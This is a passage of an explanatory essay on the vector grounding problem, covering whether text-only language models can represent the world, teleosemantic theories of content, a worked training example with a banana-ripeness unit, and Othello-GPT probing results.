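# Whether image input or a robot body is needed, or enough, for a neural network to represent the world

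## What does it mean for a network's internal state to be about something?

The vector grounding problem is the question of whether the lists of numbers inside a neural network can be about things in the world, or have only the meaning that people read into them. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière named the problem in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They argue that some language models trained only on text have internal states that are about the world. In their view, a network needs neither image input nor a robot body for this, and neither one is enough. Whether a state is about the world depends, they argue, on the history of training that shaped it.

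Coelho Mollo and Millière posted *The Vector Grounding Problem* as a preprint in April 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT. The final, peer-reviewed version appeared in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* on 27 February 2026.

### Tokens and vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, or embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that this vector starts out generic and that each layer of the network then adjusts it based on the surrounding tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can take in information from the vector for "class". The model uses the final vectors to compute a probability for every token that might come next, given the ones before it. After "To be or not to", most of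 the probability should fall on "be".

The model learns to predict the next token in pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training. An algorithm compares each prediction with the token that actually follows in the text, then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make that token more probable in that context. Over trillions of words, tokens that appear in similar contexts come to have similar vectors. The grounding debate concerns these vectors and other internal states, meaning patterns of activation that later processing in the network can use. Everyone agrees that these states carry information about how words are used with other words, but people dispute whether any of them is about things in the world, such as dogs.

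### Content, reference and intrinsic meaning

The content of a state is what it is about, and so what would make it correct or incorrect. Reference is the relation between a representation and the particular thing or property it picks out. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, the name "Paris" refers to the city, and so, arguably, does a map of it. A map that puts the Louvre on the left bank of the Seine still refers to Paris, which is why the misplaced Louvre is an error.

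Intrinsic meaning is meaning that does not depend on an outside interpreter. If ants wandering over sand happen to trace the word "dog", the shape means something only because a passer-by reads English. By contrast, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges represent those edges whether or not a neuroscientist ever observes the neurons.

A state can have intrinsic meaning even if it gets that meaning from other meaningful things. Coelho Mollo and Millière call a representation basic if its content comes from no other state that already has content, and they count the edge-detecting neurons as good candidates. A spoken sentence is not basic, because it gets its meaning from the speaker's beliefs and intentions, but they still count that meaning as intrinsic. This generous use of the word matters because it means that a language model's states could have intrinsic meaning even if that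 meaning came from the people who wrote its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière are asking whether the states have any meaning without someone reading it into them.

### From symbols to vectors

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the older form of the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). The leading approach in artificial intelligence at the time was to have programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, based only on the symbols' shapes. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, obeyed typed orders about a virtual world of blocks. In that program, "block" stood for a block because Winograd had programmed the connection. Harnad asked how the interpretation of such symbols could be intrinsic to the system "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

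Harnad illustrated the difficulty with a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would keep passing from one meaningless string to another. Harnad called this task difficult. Cryptologists manage something like it with ancient languages, but they rely on a first language and a lifetime of experience with the world. He thought that learning Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary would be impossible, and he considered this much closer to the situation of a purely symbolic program.

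*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions? (2008)* points out that the regress of defining words with other words stops once enough, though not all, of the defining words get their meaning from another source. That leaves the question of how many words are enough. Harnad proposed the senses as this source, with elementary symbols naming categories that the system had learned to recognise from sensory input. He rejected the idea that a finished symbol system "need only be hooked up to peripheral devices" to refer to things, arguing that this badly underestimates how hard it is to pick out what symbols refer to.

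Harnad expected neural networks to be part of the solution, since they seemed well suited to learning the sensory categories. Thirty years later, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) raised much the same worry about neural networks trained on text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), they define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that speakers can use *e* to evoke. Intents concern something outside language, such as a window, a date of birth or a bank account. A model trained only on expressions is given one side of every pair, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation, even in principle.

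In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is extremely good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, which only has to be coherent. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus cannot try out the design because it does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it gets by with a stock phrase of B's, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon, and the octopus fails to help. Bender and Koller argue that its earlier messages had no meaning either, and that only A had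 been making sense of them.

The octopus story combines a prediction about performance with a claim about meaning. The prediction has done badly. In 2019 Bender and Koller put the bear emergency to GPT-2, an early language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!", but today's chatbots give usable advice. Bender and Koller also supposed that an octopus without meaning could keep up the deception only by memorising infinitely many exchanges, whereas Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models have a limited capacity for memorisation and produce text found nowhere in their training data. The claim about meaning survives, because a sceptic can always reply that the reader still supplies the sense of even very good advice. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with the sceptic at least that how impressive a system's output is and whether that output has intrinsic meaning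 are separate questions, since even quite simple animals have states that are about things.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the problem keeps Harnad's circle but replaces the symbols with vectors. The change matters because the position of a word's vector reflects how people use the word, whereas Winograd could have replaced "block" with any other string throughout SHRDLU and lost nothing. But that position is still a relation to other vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors of a text-only model, one trained only on text, are ever about dogs, uranium, elections or rainstorms.

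### Five notions of grounding

One natural response is to give the model pictures, and even Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs or another link to the world. Whether this helps depends on what "grounding" means. Researchers have used the word for at least five relations, which Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish as follows.

| Notion | What it connects | Example |
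|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing in the world that it is about | the name "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | a word's representation and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "football" and representations of kicking, of the look of a pitch, of the sound of the ball |
| Relational | a word's representation and the representations of other words | "bachelor" and "unmarried", "male" |
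| Communicative | the interpretations of two speakers | a listener asks for a garbled remark again, until both take it the same way |
| Epistemic | an expression and a store of information | MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing blood infections, looks up a patient's symptoms in its medical rules |

Coelho Mollo and Millière then argue by elimination that only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. Of the alternatives they reject, sensorimotor grounding matters most for images and robots. Suppose that training has brought the vector for the word "dog" close to the vectors that a network computes from photographs of dogs. The word vector is now linked to image vectors, but those are also inside the system, and we still have to explain what makes them about dogs. If an image vector is about dogs because it resembles them in some relevant way, then the resemblance connects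 it to the animal, and the link between word and image contributes nothing to that connection.

The other three notions have the same problem. Relations among words lead only to more words. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant one exception, since the meaning of a logical word such as "and" may consist entirely in the inferences it licenses, but "and" does not stand for a thing in the world. Two speakers can settle on a common interpretation only if they already have meaningful states. The entries in a knowledge base are also representations, so their meaning needs explaining too.

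Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the vector grounding problem is still unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind. Eliminating the other kinds proves little, because Coelho Mollo and Millière define referential grounding as *whatever* makes representations hook onto the world, so the conclusion follows almost by definition. Their argument does show that a link between two representations is never sufficient on its own. But it leaves open whether the senses help fix reference, since a causal path from a dog through a camera to a vector might be part of what "whatever" covers. To exclude or limit that role, they need a positive account of how reference comes about.

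### Four claims in one thesis

The slogan that image input and embodiment are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for referential grounding packs several claims together, and they need different evidence:

1. A text-only model can have internal states with content about the world.
2. Pixel input alone does not supply such content.
3. A robot body alone does not supply it.
4. Learning history decides. A state is about something in the world when it carries information about that thing and training kept the state for that reason.

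The fourth claim applies teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state's content depends on what evolution or learning selected it to carry information about. The abstract of the 2026 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* states that language models can meet the conditions "even without multimodality or embodiment", but it doesn't address whether either would be sufficient. In their post on the paper for the Brains Blog, a philosophy site, Coelho Mollo and Millière assert that neither is necessary or sufficient.

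If images are necessary, then every system with content about the world takes in images. A single text-only model with such content would refute this, even if every other text-only model lacked it, and would also refute the claim that a body is necessary. A defender of necessity therefore has to show that no text-only model could have such content, as Bender and Koller try to show. If images are sufficient, then every system that takes them in has content about the world, and a single image-reading system without it would refute this. Refuting the claim that a body is sufficient would take a separate counterexample, a system that has a body but no such content.

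Images or a body could help a network represent the world even if they were neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Rain helps a harvest in the same way, although farmers can irrigate instead and locusts can destroy a well-watered crop. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that bodies can enhance referential grounding when combined with the right kind of training. A text-only model with *some* content about the world also wouldn't show that text can supply every kind of content. The model might represent that Paris is in France but be unable to represent a particular shade of red.

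"Sufficient" is also ambiguous: it could mean that every system with a body has content, or that adding a body always creates new content. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller moves the robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in their discussion of robots that the body adds nothing to whatever referential grounding the language model already had. In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that systems like SayCan fail to acquire grounded states. If the language model had content from its earlier training, then the combined system has both a body and content, so it cannot be a counterexample to the claim that every system with a body has content. It can only show that attaching a body need not create new content.

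A real counterexample to sufficiency in the first sense would have to be a network that has image input or a robot body but represents nothing at all. On their theory, a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, would be one if it were connected to a camera and a mechanical arm. This case is hardly interesting, as few people believe that a camera gives meaning to random numbers. The question worth arguing about is whether a trained model gains any new representations when someone adds an image encoder or a robot to it.

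It is also possible to accept some of the four claims and reject others. Someone who rejects teleosemantics may still accept the first. Millière and Buckner describe philosophers who think a language model's words refer because they continue a causal chain of use that goes back to the thing named, much as a person can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him. Someone else may accept that learning history determines what a state represents but deny that any text-only model has the right history, because training on text rewards only predicting text. So the first claim needs a premise about what training actually selects for, in addition to the theory of content.

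None of the four claims attributes a mind to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand language, are conscious, or know what their own outputs mean. Representing something does not require understanding it. Edge-detecting neurons represent edges, for example, and no one supposes that they understand edges. A reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. That is true, but Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand, and they also deny that correlation is enough for content. The reader's better objection is that meaning still enters the system from outside, through the people who produce the training text, set the targets of optimisation and interpret the results. The fourth claim depends on whether training can give a state its own standard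 of correctness, rather than one derived from those people.

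## How could learning fix what an internal state represents?

A state has its own standard of correctness if its history determines when it is wrong, regardless of how anyone outside the system interprets it. Teleosemantics bases this standard on information, use and selection. None of these presupposes that anything already has content, so the theory avoids the circularity of Harnad's Chinese dictionary. It needs all three, as adding them one at a time shows.

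### Information

Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more probable when there is smoke. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a general definition. A state S carries information about a condition C when

P(C | S) ≠ P(C)

which means that the probability of C given the state differs from the probability of C overall. Suppose that a hillside burns on one day in a hundred, but on sixty out of every hundred days when smoke hangs over it. Smoke then raises the probability of fire from 0.01 to 0.6. Rain lowers it, so rain carries information about fire too. Edge detectors in the visual cortex fit the same definition. Each of these neurons fires most when a line of a certain orientation crosses a certain spot in the visual field, so its firing makes it more probable that such a line is there.

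This definition is easy to meet. The philosopher Fred Dretske originally required much more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), he held that a state indicates a condition only if, under the right background conditions, the probability of the condition given the state is 1. Shea accepts far weaker correlations because even a faint sign of a predator is worth acting on when missing the predator means death.

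The problem with a weak definition is that information is everywhere. Every effect carries information about its causes, so smoke on a hillside carries information about dry grass and careless campers as well as fire. Large neural networks make this problem worse. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) cites a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible accidental correlations between a model's activations and the properties researchers look for grows with the size of the model. If an activation rises whenever the input concerns dogs, that may be one of these accidental correlations.

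Correlation also can't explain how a state could be mistaken. Suppose a state represents whatever causes it. Landau and Keren retell the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection that, in poor light, a horse may trigger the state that dogs usually trigger. The state must then represent something like "dog, or horse in poor light", which makes it right about the horse. The same reasoning would turn every apparent error into a correct representation. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". The state also correlates with the light that the dog reflects and with the image on the retina, and correlation alone gives no reason to say that the state represents the dog rather than these nearer causes.

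### Use

Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore add that the system must use the state, and use it because of the information it carries. Smoke might represent fire to a walker who sees it and turns back, but not to the rocks on the hillside. In the visual cortex, later areas use the edge detectors' firing to work out shapes, find food and guide movement. Shea notes that neuroscientists already reason this way. Differences in the timing of neurons' firing may carry plenty of information, but they don't count it as part of what the brain computes unless neurons further along can detect those differences. Similarly, many of the patterns a researcher can find in a network's activations may go unused by its later layers.

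The way later processing uses an internal state narrows down what the state could represent, but doesn't explain how the state could be wrong. Kanizsa's triangle is a drawing of three notched discs in which people see a triangle with edges that are not on the page. Edge detectors can fire at these missing edges. Later areas process the firing as they would if the edges were real, and the viewer might try to touch one. If the content of the firing depended only on what the neurons respond to and how the firing is used, it could just as well be "edge, or gap in a Kanizsa figure". The firing would then be accurate, and there would be no illusion.

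### Selection

A state's present behaviour can't set a standard that the state itself can fail to meet. Teleosemantics takes this standard from biology, where an organ can have a function it fails to perform. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. On the dominant view among philosophers of biology, such functions depend on history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood, which explains why hearts exist now. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function, because it doesn't explain why hearts exist now.

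In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright stated a very general version of the idea: F is the function of a thing if F is a consequence of the thing's being there, and the thing is there because it does F. This definition assigns functions to things that have none in any useful sense. Shea's examples are a small rock that stays put in a stream because it holds up a larger rock, and a leaky hose that goes on leaking because the gas poisons anyone who comes close enough to mend it. Most later theories therefore require a particular kind of history, such as natural selection or learning.

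Edge detectors have such a history, because evolution favoured animals with neurons whose firing carried information about edges that later processing could use. An edge detector that fires at the illusory edges of Kanizsa's triangle is failing to do what it was selected for, which teleosemantics calls misrepresentation. Such failures can even be common, since an animal may be better off with a predator detector that raises ten false alarms for every real hawk than with one that occasionally misses a hawk.

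The theory says that a state represents C if it carries information about C, later processing uses that information, and selection or learning kept the state because it carried that information. The theory requires all three conditions. Selection alone is not enough, since a heart has a selected function but represents nothing.

### What does the frog see?

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are often flies. It also snaps at a dark pellet dragged past it on a thread. Evolution kept the frog's visual mechanism because it helped frogs get food, so if the frog's internal state represents food, the frog is misrepresenting the pellet. But the mechanism works by responding to small, dark, moving things, and the frog makes no error if its state represents those. The best-known teleosemantic theories agree that history fixes what the state represents, but disagree about which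 part of that history matters.

| Philosopher | What a state represents | The frog's state | Is the pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (in 1986) | what it has the function of indicating | unsettled, because the frog cannot learn new ways to detect prey | unsettled |
| Ruth Millikan | what had to be the case for the system that uses the state to do its job in the usual way | frog food | yes |
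| Karen Neander | the cause to which evolution selected the system to respond | something small, dark and moving | no |
| Nicholas Shea | the condition whose correlation with the state explains success without help from a further correlation | a nutritious flying object | yes |

Millikan looks at how the frog uses the signal that triggers its tongue. The tongue mechanism has the job of feeding the frog, and in the past it did this only when the signal coincided with food, so on her view the signal represents food. Neander looks at how the signal is produced. A frog's eye cannot detect nutritional value, and evolution cannot have selected a sensitivity that frogs never had, so on her view the signal represents something small and dark. Her view still allows the frog to make mistakes, since frogs with certain kinds of brain damage attack an experimenter's hand or their own limbs. Shea compares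 how well each correlation explains the frogs' survival. The signal's correlation with small dark things explains it only if we add that such things tend to be food, whereas its correlation with food needs no such addition.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind creatures among whom a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. The mutants enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, even if no living kimu has met a snorf or could recognise one, and Millikan accepts this result. On Neander's theory, the state represents red. Pietroski adds that a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf would attract the kimu, which counts against the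 claim that they are looking for a place without snorf.

Networks could easily be in the kimu's position, because training may reward a state for an effect that depends on something the network cannot detect. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of a network's states are partly or wholly "alien", meaning that they depend on what mattered for prediction or reward and don't match any human concept. If so, defenders of a theory could be right that a state represents something and still struggle to say what in English.

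### Learning instead of evolution

Neural networks have no ancestors that survived by using edge detectors, so the theory can apply to them only if learning can also create functions. Most teleosemantic theories allow this. In one of Shea's examples, a person in an experiment learns to press the F key when one image appears and the J key when another does, because correct presses earn points that can be exchanged for money. The points explain why the person has this habit, whether or not evolution ever favoured it. A learned function need not help survival, and can even work against it. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres gains a function that does not help it survive or breed.

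Shea treats deliberate design differently. If a person builds a robot to find a power source and blow itself up there, the robot has that function because its designer intended it, and the designer's thoughts already have content. This again raises the objection that meaning enters the system from outside. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest at one point that language models undergo selection at least to the degree that other human artefacts do, because engineers choose how to build them. On Shea's view, that kind of selection would give the models only derived content. Their other claim, that the training process itself selects internal states, supports their case better.

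Learning can be hard to distinguish from design. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, points out that the settings of any PID controller, a device for holding a speed or temperature steady, also exist because they guide successful behaviour. If an engineer calculated the settings, their function comes from design. If the device adjusted them in response to its own errors, a teleosemanticist may have to accept that a very simple machine has states with content. Some critics, including the philosopher Tyler Burge, consider the standard theories too liberal for this kind of reason. Defenders can reply that a system doesn't have to do much to represent something.

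### A unit that learns about bananas

The smallest useful example of training is a single logistic unit, which turns an input *x* and a weight *w* into an output between 0 and 1:

*y* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*wx*))

Let the input be 1 if a sensor finds a banana's skin yellow and 0 if it finds it green. The target *t* is 1 if the banana is ripe and 0 if it isn't. Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all training of neural networks, calculates how a small change in the weight would affect the error and moves the weight in the direction that reduces it. For a logistic unit with the usual measure of error, the rule is

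new *w* = old *w* + learning rate × (*t* − *y*) × *x*

Suppose the unit starts with a weight of 0 and a learning rate of 1, and its first example is a yellow, ripe banana, so the input and the target are both 1. The output is 0.5, which is 0.5 below the target, so the weight rises to 0.5. For another yellow, ripe banana, the output is about 0.62, which is about 0.38 below the target, so the weight rises to about 0.88. A third yellow banana would produce an output of about 0.71. A green one would still produce 0.5, because its input is 0 and the weight multiplied by 0 is 0.

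Before training, the output was 0.5 for every banana, so it carried no information about ripeness. After training, it is higher for yellow bananas than for green ones, so it carries information about ripeness if yellow bananas are ripe more often. A gate that lets through bananas scoring above 0.6 would use this information. The remaining question is whether the two steps of arithmetic are the kind of history that gives the output a function.

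### Is gradient descent selection?

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind? (2024)* argues that training is a form of artificial selection, because weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to survive, much as traits that increase fitness are. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity (2025)* says the variation on which this selection acts comes from a large network's initial random weights. Gradient descent strengthens the patterns in those weights that happen to reduce error and weakens the others. The same paper concedes that this selection is strong and highly directed.

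Training can work very differently from natural selection, as the banana unit shows. The unit had one weight, which began at 0, and training had no rival units with other weights to choose among. The first update produced the state that carries information about ripeness. Mutations also arise regardless of whether they will help, whereas gradient descent calculates which small change would help before making it.

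One reply is to loosen the idea of selection. The philosopher Justin Garson, whose proposal is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts it as selection when some items are kept and others lost, even if nothing reproduces. This fits a large network with many initial patterns better than it fits a single weight. Another reply is to use Shea's definition, which makes the comparison with selection unnecessary. Under this definition, producing an outcome can become a function of a system by contributing, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it. Near misses can also contribute, as can the bad consequences of doing something else. Learning from an error signal fits this description almost exactly. The weight is 0.88 because earlier outputs fell short of the target, and a weight that made the outputs worse would not have lasted.

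Shea's reply seems stronger, because teleosemantics requires that a state's effects explain why the system has it, and they can do so without any competition among variants. But each update changes a great many weights in a large network, and some of the resulting states may be by-products, like the noise a heart makes. Training alone therefore does not show that any given state in the network has a function.

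*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis (2026)* argues that selection can fix the content of a state only where an organised system already uses such states, and that teleosemantics does not explain how that organisation arises. In a network with random weights, later layers receive signals from earlier ones but make no organised use of them. The producers and users of information have to form together during training. The theory therefore does not explain the moment at which a network starts to represent. The objection is weaker against claims about trained networks, because the paper accepts that selection can determine content once the organisation exists.

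### Ripe, or labelled "ripe"?

Nothing so far settles what the banana unit's output represents. Suppose two packing sheds each train such a unit. In the first, a worker bites into a banana from each bunch and enters a 1 if it is ripe. In the second, a clerk reads the label on the crate and enters a 1 if it says "ripe". If the labels are accurate, both units receive the same numbers and finish with the same weight. If present structure alone fixed content, the two units would have to represent the same thing. Teleosemantics allows them to represent different things, because the ripeness of the bananas explains the entries in the first shed and the labels explain those in the second.

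The two sheds train differently when a crate is mislabelled. Suppose the next banana is yellow and ripe but comes from a crate labelled "unripe". The taster enters a 1, and the weight in the first shed rises from 0.88 to about 1.17. The clerk enters a 0, and the weight in the second shed falls to about 0.17. Training in the second shed follows the labels even when they are wrong, and is never corrected against the bananas themselves.

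We can't conclude from this that the first unit represents ripeness and the second represents labels. The taster's entry records a verdict, which may be wrong if the taster has a cold, and this verdict stands between the unit and the banana just as the label does. The unit might also represent yellow skin, since it responds to ripeness only by responding to yellow skin. A state can correlate with a whole chain of things, some near and some far, and philosophers call the question of which one it represents the distance problem.

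Dretske illustrated the problem with sea bacteria that die in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them along the Earth's magnetic field, down towards sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. The magnets' signal is then wrong if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but correct if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Both descriptions fit the history, because the magnets helped the bacteria find water with little oxygen by indicating the field's direction.

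Dretske argued in 1986 that a state can definitely represent a distant thing, rather than the nearer signals of it, only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. No fixed list of nearer signals then covers everything the state responds to. The banana unit has only one sensor, so it fails this test, as the bacteria do. Shea would exclude it too, because his theory requires a system to produce its result in response to a range of different inputs. A network that also used smell, firmness and harvest date, and picked up further cues during training, would be a better candidate for representing ripeness. Whether learning solves the problem remains controversial, because the cues in use at any given time can still be listed.

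Neander's solution distinguishes means from ends. If evolution selected a visual system for responding to reflected light because that was how it responded to prey, and not the reverse, then the system's states represent the prey. For the bananas, this favours ripeness over yellow skin. It also seems to favour ripeness over the label, even in the second shed, because the label never affects the sensor, and a unit cannot have the function of responding to something that never affects it. Ripening does affect the sensor, by turning the skin yellow.

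Shea's theory appears to support the opposite conclusion. The second unit succeeds in training when it matches the label, and its correlation with the label explains that success directly. Its correlation with ripeness explains it only if we add that ripe bananas usually come in crates labelled "ripe". So two theories on which learning history determines content can assign different contents to the same unit. Anyone who argues that a trained network represents the world, and not merely its training data, has to defend a particular version of teleosemantics as well as the general idea.

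### Proximate and ultimate functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish two levels of function. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and the text alone determines whether it succeeds. Its ultimate functions are the broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. They agree that the proximate function is too narrow to connect the model's states to the world, which requires a world-involving function, one whose success depends on facts outside the text. In the second shed, the unit's proximate function is to match the label, and an ultimate function would be to pick out ripe bananas.

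The shed owner's desire for ripe bananas doesn't give the unit the ultimate function, since that would be a function from design. In evolution, distant effects can count because they feed back into which animals survive. The encyclopedia describes antelopes in which a new form of haemoglobin improved oxygen uptake. This let them graze on higher ground, which improved their diet and their chances of breeding, and all these effects helped the trait spread. In training, the last effect that counts is whether the output matches the target. If customers of the second shed receive hard green bananas from crates labelled "ripe", their complaints don't change the weight.

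A fact outside the data can still shape a network in two ways. It can help determine the target, as when someone tastes the banana, or when training rewards a model for answers that people have checked. Or tracking the fact can help the network hit a target that consists only of data. Suppose a larger network has to predict many labels, such as "ripe", "ship today" and "for baking", from colour, smell and harvest date. An efficient solution might be to compute a single internal estimate of ripeness and use it for every label. Training would then keep this internal state because it carries information about ripeness, even though the network is scored only on its labels.

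"Ultimate" is an odd word for the second case, in which ripeness is the means and the label is the end. But a means can have its own function, and that function can concern something that isn't part of the function of the whole system. Edge detectors, for example, represent edges even though detecting edges helps an animal only by helping it find food and avoid harm.

The second way works only if training kept the state because it carried information about the fact, not about the habits of whoever produced the data. If the clerks start writing "ripe" on every crate that leaves on a Friday, a state that tracks the clerks' habits will predict labels better than one that tracks the bananas' ripeness, and training will move towards it. In a real network, some internal states may track the fact and others the habits. The best evidence of which one a state tracks comes from cases where the data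 don't match the fact.

### New contents from old rules

A large network is trained on a limited number of cases and can later receive sentences or images that are new to it. If what a state represents depends on the network's past, it may seem that a state the network has never been in before could not represent anything.

Millikan answered this worry with the example of the honeybee dance. A bee that has found nectar performs a waggle run inside the hive. The angle between the run and the vertical matches the angle between the nectar and the direction of the sun, and the length of the run corresponds to the distance. Suppose that no bee has ever danced at exactly 42.5 degrees. The first bee to do so would still send the others off at 42.5 degrees to the sun, and its dance would still be wrong if there were no nectar there. Evolution selected bees that produced and followed dances according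 to a general rule, rather than selecting each dance separately, and that rule determines what each new dance represents.

The same reasoning applies to a trained network. If the banana sensor reported shade as a number between 0 and 1, training on a few hundred shades could also fix what its output represents for a shade outside the training set. Shea adds the condition that the correlation behind the rule must hold in the new case for the same reason as in the old ones. For example, a person might fall ill after eating meat whose shade of green was a sign of bacteria, and then avoid all food of that colour. If some leaves of the same shade contain a plant toxin, the person is right to avoid them, but only by luck, because a different cause links the colour to the poison.

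The learning rule also has to be specific enough to determine what a state represents. Shea compares two kinds of learning that can happen without reward. Infants have an evolved mechanism for learning to recognise people by their faces, so when an infant learns a new face, the resulting state has the function of tracking that particular person. Classical conditioning, through which Pavlov's dogs learned to associate a signal with food, is far more general. Its evolved function is to track *something* useful that goes with a pattern in the input, so what a new association represents is undetermined until feedback on behaviour narrows it down. The rule "reduce the error" is at least as general as conditioning, so it cannot determine whether a unit represents ripeness, yellow skin or the word on a crate. The unit's content has to come from the particular bananas and entries that trained it.

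## Can a model trained only on text represent things outside text?

A language model in pre-training is in much the same position as the unit in the second packing shed. The clerk there copied labels without looking at the bananas, and the model is trained to predict tokens that people wrote, whether or not what they wrote was true. For the model to represent uranium or Canberra, some of its states must carry information about them, later layers must use that information, and training must have kept those states because they carried it.

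### Information at second hand

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it. They learned the word from teachers and journalists, who learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to people who handled the metal. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in such chains. They add that people learn what democracies and universities are in a similar way, through shared practices rather than contact with a particular document or building.

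Under Shea's definition, a state can carry information about something however many steps link the two. Suppose one internal state leads a model to continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", and another leads it to continue the same phrase about Canada with "Ottawa". If someone picks a country at random, the state the model enters changes the probability that a given city is the capital, because governments meet in certain cities, people write about this, and training fitted the model's weights to what they wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe research in which Liétard and colleagues (2021) predicted the GPS coordinates of cities from the internal states of several language models. The predictions were better than chance for every model and more accurate for larger models.

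Word order also reflects the world. The verbs in "Veni, vidi, vici" follow the order of the events, and people tend to mention what is nearer first, as in "here and there". Coelho Mollo and Millière use such patterns to argue against Bender and Koller's sharp division between form and meaning. The patterns are real, but they carry information about time and distance in general and very little about any particular thing, so the capital cities are better evidence.

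*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) objects that a model reaches truths about the world only through its training text and people's ratings of its answers. People can alter both at will, so nothing guarantees that the model's states stay connected to the world. That is true, but teleosemantics requires only a correlation. A forged chemistry textbook would give a student beliefs that were false but still about uranium.

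The comparison with people is limited, because a student who hears about uranium has already held metal things and felt their weight, whereas a text-only model learns everything through what people have written. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière call this complete dependence on human mediation a substantial difference from the biological case. The model's states can still carry information, which is the easiest of the three conditions to meet. It is much harder to establish whether training gave any state the *function* of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a tentative argument from pre-training and a more confident one from post-training.

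### Why prediction can favour hidden causes

The argument from pre-training is that, in some domains, the most efficient way to predict text is to keep track of whatever produced it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use a test case small enough to show why. A walker starts at the left end of a row of five places. At each step it moves right, moves left or stays put, choosing at random among the moves possible from its current place. A transcript records each step as R, L or a mark for staying, and a network learns to predict the next entry from the earlier ones. At the left end, the network should give L a probability of zero and the other two a half each. Away from the ends, it should give each entry a third.

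A network cannot memorise which entries can follow every possible history, because there are 14,411 possible transcripts of ten steps and more than 10⁴³ of a hundred steps, the length that Vafa and colleagues used, and their training set held only about 100,000. It can instead subtract the number of Ls from the number of Rs. The result is the walker's position, from 0 at the left end to 4 at the right end, which is not written in any transcript. A network that computes this position can predict what may follow histories that were not in its training data, and because training rewards better predictions, training tends to keep whatever states encode the position.

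The same could happen with ordinary text. If thousands of people describe walks through one town, their descriptions all reflect the same street layout, and storing an internal estimate of that layout would take less room than storing each description separately.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for this argument comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on transcripts of Othello games (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing a disc, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, which turns the trapped discs over. The model's vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square on which players can place a disc (the middle four squares start full). Each word began as a random vector, so the model started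 with no information about which squares are neighbours, and nobody gave it the rules.

Li and colleagues trained one version on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games and held back the rest for testing. They trained another on 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random. They then checked whether the move to which each model gave the highest probability was legal.

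To find out whether the models kept track of the board, the team trained probes. A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activations, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear probe has an extra layer and can detect more complicated patterns. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives error rates in per cent and, for the probes, shows the best result from any layer.

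| | Untrained network | Championship games | Random legal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal top prediction | 93.29 | 5.17 | 0.01 |
| Linear probe | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
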